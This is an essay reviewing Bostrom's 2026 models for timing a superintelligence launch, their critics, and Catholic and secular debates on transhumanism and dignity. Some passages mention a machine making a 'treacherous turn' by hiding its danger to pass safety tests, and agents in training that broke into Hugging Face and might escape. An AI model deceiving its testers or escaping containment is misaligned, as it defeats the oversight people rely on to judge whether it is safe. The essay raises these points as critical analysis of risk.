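In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without it, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day while nobody has a superintelligence to develop cures. Bostrom rejects some critics' comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy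 person risks death for no good reason. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

A surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to it, and if that patient dies the rest of humanity carries on. A failed superintelligence, by contrast, might kill everyone, including people who had refused, and there would be no later generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations out by taking a person-affecting view, which here means counting only what happens to people now alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether machines could have moral standing.

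### Safety before speed in 2003

Bostrom gave nearly the opposite advice in his essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) because he counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that each year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible happy lives. But galaxies will last for billions of years, so a few years' delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of it. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

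The essay became very influential. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, calls it the intellectual foundation for treating AI as unlike any other policy question. The 2026 paper does not contradict the essay, because the two works count different people. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to modify his conclusion, because people now alive can benefit from a technology only if it arrives before they die.

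He made the case against ageing more vividly in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon eats thousands of people every day. The kingdom delivers them by train, and its sages explain why this is natural and even good. Eventually engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king is horrified to realise they could have started years earlier. The dragon represents ageing, and Bostrom thought people had become too used to it to fight it properly.

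More had used a similar argument against Bill Joy in 2000, long before he used it against Yudkowsky. The fable is a good argument for medical research, but it leaves out what Yudkowsky fears, because the missile threatens only the dragon. In the 2026 paper, the weapon might also destroy the kingdom, and Bostrom asks how large that risk could be before people should leave the dragon alone.

### The 97 per cent threshold

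His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one.

1. Without superintelligence, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. This is roughly world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30.
2. With an aligned superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. A constant risk of 0.07 per cent a year gives an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
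3. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent.

Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 minus the ratio of expected years without superintelligence to expected years with it. If life afterwards is also twice as good, each of those years counts double and the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to an expected 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The famous figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing.

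Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) told Brazilian readers that, by the paper's logic, building superintelligence would be justified even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. When a reader made a similar point online, Bostrom answered that calling 97 per cent an acceptable risk would be highly misleading. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and it leaves out much else that matters. He is right, but he partly invited the misreading by heading his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk".

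A break-even figure is also a poor guide when people have a third option, which is to wait. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and safety research halves it every year. Launching now easily passes the test, because it gives an expected 700 years of life rather than 40. But waiting just under four years cuts the risk to about 3 per cent and raises the expectation to about 1,230 years, even after accounting for everyone who dies while waiting.

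### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore uses his next model to find the best date to launch superintelligence. He assumes that research removes a fixed fraction of the risk each year, and that 2.5 per cent of the people alive die each year before the launch. Waiting makes sense as long as the reduction in risk is expected to save more people than die during the wait.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Another year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people will die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the launch, so the year also costs about two points. The two sides almost balance, and the best delay is only eight months. More exactly, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

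(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a tenth a year). In this example the formula gives 19 per cent.

In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best delay is short both when research is very fast and when it is very slow. It is 1.7 years if research removes nine-tenths of the risk each year, and 9.4 years if it removes one-tenth. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die before the wait did them much good. But if the starting risk is 99 per cent, the best delay at that same slow rate is about 36 years, and with no progress at all the best choice is never to launch. So someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could accept the model and still oppose launching for a long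 time.

The assumed death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population, not 2.5 per cent. The constant rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With the real rate, the extra year in the example would still remove two points of risk, and deaths during that year would offset only about 0.6 points of that gain. The error shrinks over longer delays because the people now alive will be older and die at a higher rate.

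### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom then adds further assumptions. The table shows how they change the best delay when the starting risk is 50 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Research lowers the risk over time | 9.4 years | Later than launching at once |
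| People discount future years by 3 per cent a year | 11.3 years | Later |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | Earlier |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before | 8.4 years | Later |

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the further away they are. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The possible gain is then less than twice the possible loss, instead of 35 times. In the simplest model, this alone lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 per cent. If people care much less about the distant future than about next year, most of the case for taking very high risks disappears.

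The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people in this example should still wait about three and a half years to get the best possible chance of reaching that life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future favours an earlier launch rather than a later one, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

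The last row of the table allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses health economics estimates that doubling a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, so his cautious person would refuse the toss. Allowing for this caution delays the best launch date by less than two years. After the full 8.4 years, the chance that launching kills everyone is still about 21 per cent, so launching can be the best choice at that risk even in the cautious version of the model.

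### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, the same rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year for better safety research, whereas someone with a one-in-three chance of dying this year loses a great deal. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, which also makes an earlier date better for them.

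Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from one. But if a person who has lived 70 years counts as well off because they have already had a full life, the young have the stronger claim to protection, and the best launch date is considerably later.

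Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that many old people value their remaining time highly even in bad conditions, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

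### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it fully. He favors pausing at that point because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them.

In Bostrom's example, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, then at 25 per cent a year for one year. Over those 1.3 years, a starting risk of 50 per cent falls to about 26 per cent. If later research removes only 5 per cent of the risk each year, a longer pause would lose more lives than it saved, so 1.3 years is the best length. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also covers a world where AGI would normally be five years away. If people could skip those five years, the best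 plan at the same starting risk would be to get AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years from now.

This result depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom chose those rates to illustrate the idea, not from measurements. The model also places all the risk of AI takeover at launch, so a machine still in the laboratory can do no harm, although Bostrom separately considers a higher death rate from weaker AI systems during the pause. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in training. If a much more capable machine could escape in the same way, people who hurried to build it before pausing might pause too late.

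Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare Bostrom's advice to catching a falling knife, because a pause that comes slightly too early or too late could fail. A laboratory would have to recognise that it had reached AGI and stop when stopping would cost it the most money.

Bostrom also considers a version in which researchers test the machine and use the results to decide when to launch it. If the machine has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it fails each test 80 per cent of the time, so repeated failures would give people a reason to wait. But a dangerous machine making the treacherous turn he described in 2014 would hide the danger and pass the tests. He acknowledges that the value of testing depends on the quality of the tests, but his calculation assumes that more dangerous machines fail more often.

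The leading company could pause on its own until a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. He worries that a government moratorium could push the work into the military, and that an international ban could become permanent or create a totalitarian enforcer. But he says the leading company is only a few months ahead, and it may be unclear which company leads. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement between competitors, and perhaps between America and China. He suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This is close to what the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to make possible.

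### An unequal deal

Bostrom's models assume that everyone who survives gets the longer life. If only one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest got their usual 40, the average would be 176 years, and a launch would raise average life expectancy at any risk up to 77 per cent. But nine people out of ten would be taking that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats this as outside the paper's scope. He also gives life after a successful launch a positive value in every case, so the models leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machine.

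A launch could also kill some people and spare others. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of humanity killed. One reader used this to describe a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent very long lives. The expected years of life are the same as in a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, but almost everybody would find this deal monstrous.

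Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology continue, even when the totals match, and that the reader's deal would leave people with extremely unequal lives. The first reply is weaker if a company knows the odds and launches anyway, because the company is then doing more than letting something happen. The second is right about the inequality, but it is strange to prefer a gamble because everyone will die together if it fails. The reader pointed out that the surviving 3 per cent could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore think Bostrom's gamble is worse than the reader's monstrous deal.

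### Future generations and the wishes of the living

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the paper's policy recommendations reckless and objects above all to its exclusive focus on people alive today. He also notes that in the paper's models, launching at once is sometimes the best choice even at a 95 per cent risk of extinction. This happens only if safety research achieves nothing, so that waiting has no benefit, but it still shows how little extinction matters in the models when future people are left out.

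A modest concern for future people would allow a much longer delay. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The best delay for people now alive is then about nine years, which leaves a 32 per cent risk and an expected 774 years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future people, they could wait about 22 years and launch at half the risk, 16 per cent.

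A supporter of Bostrom's paper made the opposite complaint about longtermism. If 10²³ possible people count equally with the living, the eight billion alive today become negligible in comparison, and almost any sacrifice by them seems justified. This is a serious objection to the reasoning in "Astronomical Waste", but people can reject that reasoning and still give future people some weight. Most people's views probably lie between giving future people equal weight and giving them none, and Bostrom has published an analysis of each extreme.

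Bostrom told critics that he did not consider the person-affecting view correct, or the view he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be part of a better view, and that philosophers sometimes have to examine a complicated question one part at a time. He left the analysis that counts future people for later and admitted he might never do it. Häggström rejects this defense because Bostrom chose which analysis to publish first, at a time when companies are racing to build superintelligence.

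Even someone who counts only living people has to decide what is good for them, and Bostrom mainly counts the length and quality of their lives. He notes that an old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that both wishes concern people who already exist. He also cares about generations not yet born, and no opposite wish cancels this one. Extinction would end the hopes of a childless couple who want a family, and of anyone who wants their language or life's work to continue.

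When a reader raised this, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had postponed. But these are wishes of people now alive, so a person-affecting view can include them without counting future people. It is hard to find out how strong these wishes are. Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) found that most people asked in a simple way did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Many more did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

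### Would superintelligence end ageing?

On *The a16z Show* in November 2026, Bostrom called a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years "quite conservative", because a superintelligence might also reduce accidents and other causes of death. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long. The figure follows from assuming that the risk of dying stops rising with age.

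In the models, death rates fall to this level as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom says of AI slightly below the level of AGI that new medicines would need long clinical trials and more time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might need fewer trials, but it could hardly learn a drug's effects over 30 years without waiting for part of that time, so Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies.

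In the simplest calculation, a cure that arrived 20 years after the launch would lower the threshold only from 97 to 95 per cent. Doubt about whether a cure is possible also has less effect than one might expect. Even if a successful superintelligence had only a 5 per cent chance of ending ageing and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, average remaining life would be 108 years, and a 63 per cent risk of killing everyone would still be worth taking. This is a reason to distrust the method, because a small chance of a huge benefit can outweigh almost anything. Torres makes the same complaint about longtermism, where the huge number is the size of the future population rather than the length of each person's life.

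People might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. If they became confident that ordinary medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people now alive could expect to see it. He calculates how lower death rates would change the best launch date, but does not estimate how likely those rates are. When readers raised this, he answered that longevity research has made slow progress so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, David Wood's proposal to get the benefits of AGI from safer kinds of AI would weaken the case for hurrying, because people could try another way to treat ageing first.

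### Asking the patient

Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, which a surgeon normally needs from the patient. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the risk, but he does not demand unanimity, because that would amount to a permanent ban. Bostrom told another critic that the patient would make the final decision but could still use an analysis of the risks and benefits. He also expected the real decision about AI to come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate. He may well be right, which makes it more important to know how people with power will use his argument.

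Häggström expects people to misuse the paper. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which lets someone claim that people should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the more modest claim that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom states his assumptions early and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and he ends with advice to move quickly. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said it had happened to much of his other work.

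Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept the gamble. He thinks most would find the question absurd if they were offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, and people who are close to death might well answer differently. Some people would refuse however low the risk, because they do not want to live for a thousand years or do not want to live in the world a superintelligence would make.

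## Human dignity and the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 25, 2026. Part of its third chapter attacks transhumanism on grounds that better safety engineering would not address. Some people would turn down a thousand-year life even if a superintelligence could provide it without risk, and this part of the encyclical gives them a reason. Leo also wrote a great deal about ordinary AI, but his objections there are of a different kind.

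### What Leo objects to

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) marks the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIV contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel, who have one language and one technology, build a tower to make a name for themselves and end up scattered. Nehemiah finds Jerusalem in ruins and gives each family a section of the wall to rebuild. Leo XIV describes technology as part of human history from the beginning and does not consider it an enemy, but he worries that private companies with more resources than many governments now direct its development.

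On transhumanism, he quotes *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), which the International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians, had published two months earlier. That document defines both transhumanism and posthumanism more fully. It describes transhumanism much as the movement does, stressing the hope of overcoming ageing and death and directing human evolution. Posthumanists deny that there is any "human form" worth preserving and treat the boundary between people and machines as fluid. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* calls transhumanism presumptuous and posthumanism a form of escapism.

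Max More could accept most of the first definition, but not the charge that transhumanists take a "naively uncritical view" of progress. That charge is unfair to a movement whose own FAQ warned that superintelligence might cause human extinction. The second definition needs care, because a person who hopes to become posthuman is not necessarily a posthumanist. Someone who wants to live for centuries with a better memory still puts human beings at the centre. Larry Page and Richard Sutton, who would accept machines succeeding humans, are closer to posthumanism, though academic posthumanists have mostly been more interested in questioning human superiority than in building something that surpasses humans.

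Leo's own case begins with dignity, which he holds does not depend on what a person can do. The Commission explains why, calling dignity infinite and "the result of a free gift that precedes us". On this view, a newborn, a physicist and a man with advanced dementia have equal dignity. It would follow that a machine cleverer than all three would not deserve more respect for being clever.

If dignity does not depend on abilities, people cannot lose it by gaining new ones, so a woman with an artificial memory would have the same dignity as her unenhanced sister. Leo therefore needs more than this idea to object to transhumanist enhancement, and he makes two further arguments.

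The entrepreneur David Orban, who replied from the transhumanist side, quotes Leo's statement that human limits are not "an error to be corrected" and that people often flourish through them. In *Where the Pope is right about AI, and where Rome risks a second Galileo*, Orban (2026) answers that society shows every day how far people can take this idea, for example when parents keep modern medicine from their children. His reply would be strong against someone who wanted people to accept every limit, but the Commission explicitly rejects that view and writes that people must not resign themselves to "all the limitations and fragilities of life".

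Some limits are worth keeping, but it is hard to tell which. One possible test is whether removing a limit would also remove the good that people find in it. A surgeon who repairs a child's heart takes away an occasion for the child's parents to be brave, but nobody regrets this, because they can be brave about something else. By contrast, someone who needed nobody for anything would miss much of what makes friendship and family life good. Ageing is a difficult case. It gives grown children a chance to look after the parents who looked after them, but most would gladly give up that chance to have their parents healthy again.

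Leo also fears that people will come to see a human being as "a project to be optimized". Optimizing requires a target, and anyone far from the target starts to look like a failure. A father who paid for a gene that usually improves musical ability might love his daughter and still find it hard not to feel that something had gone wrong when she plays badly. Paying for piano lessons can have the same effect. The argument gives people a reason to watch how they treat each other, whatever technology they use, but it doesn't show that enhancement must lead to this attitude.

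### What he asks for

Leo wants regulation that can restrain technological power, and he wants ordinary people to help decide where technology is going. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* highlights his call to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from monopolies and opening it to public debate so that it does not dominate people. He also asks for a just transition that protects people who cannot or will not keep up with the machines, and for slower adoption where needed.

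Slow adoption can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees that a technology is useful. Suppose a city has 1,000 clerks whose work a program can do, and its colleges can retrain 100 of them a year. If employers replace all the clerks at once, the last of them will wait nine years for a place. If employers replace 100 a year, none will have to wait. Replacing them gradually gives up some savings but spares clerks years of unemployment.

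None of this is a ban, and Leo does not mention superintelligence or AGI by name, which disappointed people who had hoped for an ally. Olle Häggström, who had criticised Bostrom's paper on timing a few months earlier, responded in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He could forgive other weaknesses for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies and reckless accelerationists, but he considers it a worse flaw that the Pope never discusses the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* makes a similar complaint, and suggests that the head of an AI laboratory would much rather be lectured about water consumption and data.

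Both had some reason to expect more, because the Vatican had gone further sixteen months earlier in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note mentions the idea that AGI might become a superintelligence and bring "super-longevity". It says that some people fear these possibilities could "eclipse the human person", while others welcome them. Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, had told Transformer that nobody should be allowed to develop it without sufficient oversight. Leo could have included this objection, since it concerns how superintelligence is developed and fits with the rest of his letter.

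Leo may have left out superintelligence because he does not believe machines are intelligent in the full sense. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate" intelligence, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. The reasoning is in *Antiqua et nova*, which argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, with a body, feelings and relationships, so the word "intelligence" means something different when engineers apply it to a machine that performs tasks. The argument is close to John Searle's, and a capable machine would be no less dangerous if either were correct.

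Orban disagrees strongly with Leo, and the "second Galileo" of his title refers to the Church's condemnation of the astronomer in 1633 for teaching that the Earth moves around the Sun. The comparison is unfair because Leo does not rest human dignity on a prediction about machines, and does not need to. If scientists found good evidence next year that some machine felt pain, Leo would have been wrong about machines, but the man with dementia would have the same dignity as before.

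The encyclical objects to the aim of transhumanism, but most of its objections to AI are to how it is built and used. A person who follows Leo would therefore judge different plans for superintelligence differently. He would oppose building it so that people could leave their humanity behind or be replaced by machines, even if it were proven safe. He could accept building it to cure malaria if he were satisfied about who controlled it and what would happen to people who lost their work.

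### Fukuyama, Habermas and Sandel

Three well-known thinkers had made similar arguments around the turn of the century, mostly without mentioning God. All three were thinking about changes to human biology.

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, and wrote that its first victim "might be equality". He argued that people in democracies treat one another as equals, despite enormous differences in looks, strength and intelligence, because they believe everyone shares some human essence that matters more. Fukuyama had called this essence "Factor X" in his book *Our Posthuman Future*. He asked what rights people would claim if they changed it in themselves and their children, and what rights they would leave to everyone else. He also thought good and bad human qualities are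 linked, so anyone who tried to remove only the bad ones could lose good ones too; people who never felt jealous, for example, might never feel love.

Fukuyama never defines Factor X precisely. He argues that it can't be any single quality, such as reason, language or emotion, and must be all of them working together. This makes it hard to know when someone has lost it. It is hard to believe that a man would stop being his neighbour's equal if a pill improved his memory by a tenth. Fukuyama's worry about politics is easier to accept, because people have often denied rights to others over differences much smaller than those genetic engineers might one day produce.

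In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas imagined a young woman who learns that her parents chose some of her genes to give her a particular talent. If they had only pushed her into music, she could have argued with them, rebelled and taken up engineering, but she can't argue with a decision they made about her cells before she was born. Habermas thought this could stop her from seeing herself as the author of her own life and from regarding the people who designed her as her equals. He accepted genetic treatment of serious diseases, because doctors can safely assume that the future patient would agree.

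Habermas's argument does not apply to adults who choose to enhance themselves, so it is not an objection to most of what More wants. It may apply better to superintelligence, although Habermas was not writing about that. If a machine far cleverer than people arranged the world for their benefit, they could still be troubled by living under decisions that they had not made and could not effectively dispute.

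Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, thought Habermas had missed the main problem, because no child chooses her own genes, whether her parents plan them or not. In "The Case Against Perfection", a 2004 essay in *The Atlantic* that he later made into a book, Sandel objected to the drive for mastery behind enhancement. He thought people should appreciate their talents and children as gifts that are not entirely their own doing.

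Sandel expected people to lose solidarity if they stopped thinking this way, and he used insurance to explain why. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will need treatment costing $100,000, but nobody knows who. Each can pay $1,000 into a fund that covers whoever falls ill. If a perfect genetic test identifies the patient in advance, the other 99 have no selfish reason to stay in the fund. Similarly, Sandel thought, people who see their abilities as partly luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky, but people who had chosen their abilities might think they deserved everything they earned.

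He insisted that one need not be religious to think of life as a gift. A person can feel grateful for a talent without believing that anyone gave it to her. It is less clear why improving it would be wrong. If God gave her the talent for a purpose, changing it might defeat that purpose, but a talent she has by chance has no purpose to defeat.

| | Technology discussed | What people might lose | Does the argument need God? |
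|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas, 2001 | Biology only: genes that parents choose | The sense of being the author of one's own life | No |
| Fukuyama, 2004 | Biology only: drugs, genetic engineering and longer life | The basis of equal rights | No |
| Sandel, 2004 | Biology only: enhancement of bodies, minds and children | Humility and solidarity | Sandel says no |
| Vatican, 2025 | AI, with superintelligence as a possibility | A full understanding of human intelligence | In part |
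| Leo XIV, 2026 | AI and human enhancement | Equal regard for people with fewer abilities | In part |

### Bostrom's two kinds of dignity

Nick Bostrom answered the earlier critics in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", a 2005 article in the journal *Bioethics*. He pointed out that "dignity" can mean either a moral status, the right to basic respect that every person has equally, or a quality of being worthy or admirable, which some people have more of than others. Guards who treat a prisoner cruelly violate his dignity in the first sense, and if he bears the treatment calmly, he shows dignity in the second.

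Bostrom argued that posthumans could have both. Western societies once denied full moral status to women and people who were not white, and later extended it to them without taking it from white men. They could extend it to enhanced people in the same way. Posthumans might also have more dignity in the second sense, if they used their abilities to become wiser and more generous.

He answered the language of gifts by arguing that cancer, malaria and dementia are gifts of nature too, and that people are right to refuse them. He thought human nature also includes tendencies towards murder and cheating that nobody should respect merely because they are natural. He replied to Habermas that health, intelligence and self-control usually give a child more possible lives to choose from. The young woman with the musical gene can still become an engineer.

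These are good replies to the claim that enhancement is degrading in itself. Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama's political worry depends more on circumstances. He noted that modern societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that law and common interests generally stop the strong and clever from enslaving the rest. That argument holds because even the strongest person alive is weaker than a few dozen others acting together. Bostrom's 2014 book is about a mind that would not have this limit, so he could not offer the same reassurance about superintelligence.

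Bostrom and Leo both think that every human being has the same basic status regardless of ability, but they disagree about who else might have it. Bostrom would include conscious machines that matched people, as he wrote with Yudkowsky in 2014, whereas the Commission says human beings have a unique place among creatures because of their relationship with God.

### Becoming more than human with God's help

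Leo wants people to change through grace, God's help in becoming more than they could manage by themselves. He discusses this in a part of his third chapter headed "The authentic 'more than human'". The International Theological Commission titles its conclusion "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation", referring to the old Christian teaching that people can come to share in the life of God. The Commission distinguishes several ways people can face being finite. They can make finitude everything, escape into a "fictitious infinity", try to come to terms with their limits, or live with the tension and hope to receive fulfilment as a gift. The Commission recommends the last, and thinks transhumanists are trying to make for themselves what only God can give.

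Religious transhumanists reply that God may give it through human work. Christians do not usually think a patient lacks faith because she takes antibiotics as well as praying. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian Orthodox librarian Nikolai Fyodorov took this idea to an extreme, teaching that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, has an easier starting point than most because Mormons already believe that people can become like God.

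Some Christian transhumanists welcomed much of the encyclical. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response from a Christian transhumanist newsletter, praises its pastoral approach and takes from it the question of what the new technologies will do to "uplift the least among us". That question can support enhancement, since a cheap treatment that prevented dementia would do most for people who cannot afford nursing care. An expensive treatment that raised the intelligence of people who were already clever would be harder to defend.

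The Franciscan sister and theologian Ilia Delio takes a more ambitious argument from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He thought evolution had a direction, with matter becoming more complex, then living, then conscious, and human minds now joining into a layer of thought around the Earth. He expected this process to end at the Omega Point, where everything would unite in Christ. In 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics about errors in his work, though later popes have quoted him with approval.

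In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), Delio treats AI as a further step in this process. She has little enthusiasm for the hope of individual immortality, and agrees with the Commission's complaint that transhumanists take an individualistic view of human destiny. She prefers technology that connects people more deeply with each other and with the world. But the Commission thinks that blurring the boundary between people and machines devalues the human, whereas Delio thinks that human beings have always been unfinished and that blurring it could produce a more connected kind of person.

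Her argument depends on God more than Leo's does. Like Beff Jezos and bayeslord, she has to explain why the universe's direction is good, and she answers that it leads to Christ. Someone who doesn't share her faith has no reason to accept that answer, and without it the trend towards complexity could just as easily end in a planet full of busy, connected and unhappy minds. Even a believer might doubt that every increase in connection leads the right way, and Leo would cite Babel, whose builders were closely connected, as a counterexample.

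Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen, who study religion and transhumanism, told AI and Faith that the two are in "a dynamic process of mutual reinterpretation" and not simply in conflict. This seems true of Delio and the Mormons. It is less clear that the Vatican has reinterpreted anything, since the teaching on divinisation is many centuries older than transhumanism.

### How much of the argument survives without God

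Most of the people AI research will affect are not Catholic, so it matters how much of the encyclical a non-believer can accept.

People have agreed on human dignity before without agreeing about God. While the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s, UNESCO, then under Julian Huxley, asked thinkers from many traditions about its philosophical basis. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported a remark that they agreed about the rights "but on condition that no one asks us why". The agreement worked because everybody already knew who counted as human. Posthumans and conscious machines would make it much harder to avoid asking why, since people could hardly decide whether such beings have rights without saying why humans do.

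The political philosopher John Rawls offers one secular answer. He thought moral equality might work like being inside a circle, where some points are closer to the centre than others but all are equally inside. Anyone whose capacity for a sense of justice meets some minimum is owed equal justice, and a greater capacity does not entitle them to more. On this view, a superintelligence could at most be owed the same justice as everyone else. This leads to Leo's conclusion that greater intelligence does not bring greater dignity, without appealing to God.

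Basing dignity on a capacity also gives Leo less than he wants. A man with very advanced dementia may have lost that capacity, and a machine might acquire it. Rawls tried to include infants by counting potential capacities, but this does not help someone whose abilities will never return. Basing dignity on membership in the human species would include the man and exclude the machine, but it would require an explanation of why species should matter, which Peter Singer has demanded for fifty years. Leo can say that God loves the man, while a non-believer can say that his family loves him, that he can still suffer, and that a society which abandoned him would be frightening to grow old in. The non-believer's reasons are good ones for caring for him, but they do not show that his dignity is infinite.

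The argument about limits also has a secular form. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a Czech play whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened, and she has become cold and bored. She stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived forever would either exhaust their interests as she did or change so much that the later life hardly belonged to them. This might be true of eternity but not of 300 years, and Elina can stop when she has had enough. Her story is a reason to let people refuse a longer life or give one up, but it isn't much of a reason to prevent them from having one.

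The worry about optimizing people does not depend on theology. Any parent or employer can recognise it, and it grows more serious as the tools improve.

A non-believer can thus accept that people deserve equal respect whatever their abilities, and that nobody should have to become something else to keep it. Orban, who wants enhancement, also accepts that people have a right to remain dignified without choosing it. Torres worries that people who decline enhancement could end up powerless, so protecting this right may require some of the slower adoption Leo asks for. But the right does not entitle them to stop others from choosing enhancement.

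Leo's language of dignity also suggests a secular objection to superintelligence itself, though he doesn't develop it. Suppose a perfectly aligned superintelligence kept everyone healthy, settled every dispute fairly and was never wrong. People could still hold elections, but it would be foolish to vote against its advice. A person might reasonably think that humanity had given up something important, much as an adult would by letting a wise parent make all his decisions. This objection would apply even if superintelligence were proven safe. How much it should count against curing every disease is a separate question, and the parent of a sick child would probably answer it differently from someone whose family is healthy.

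### Thiel and the Antichrist
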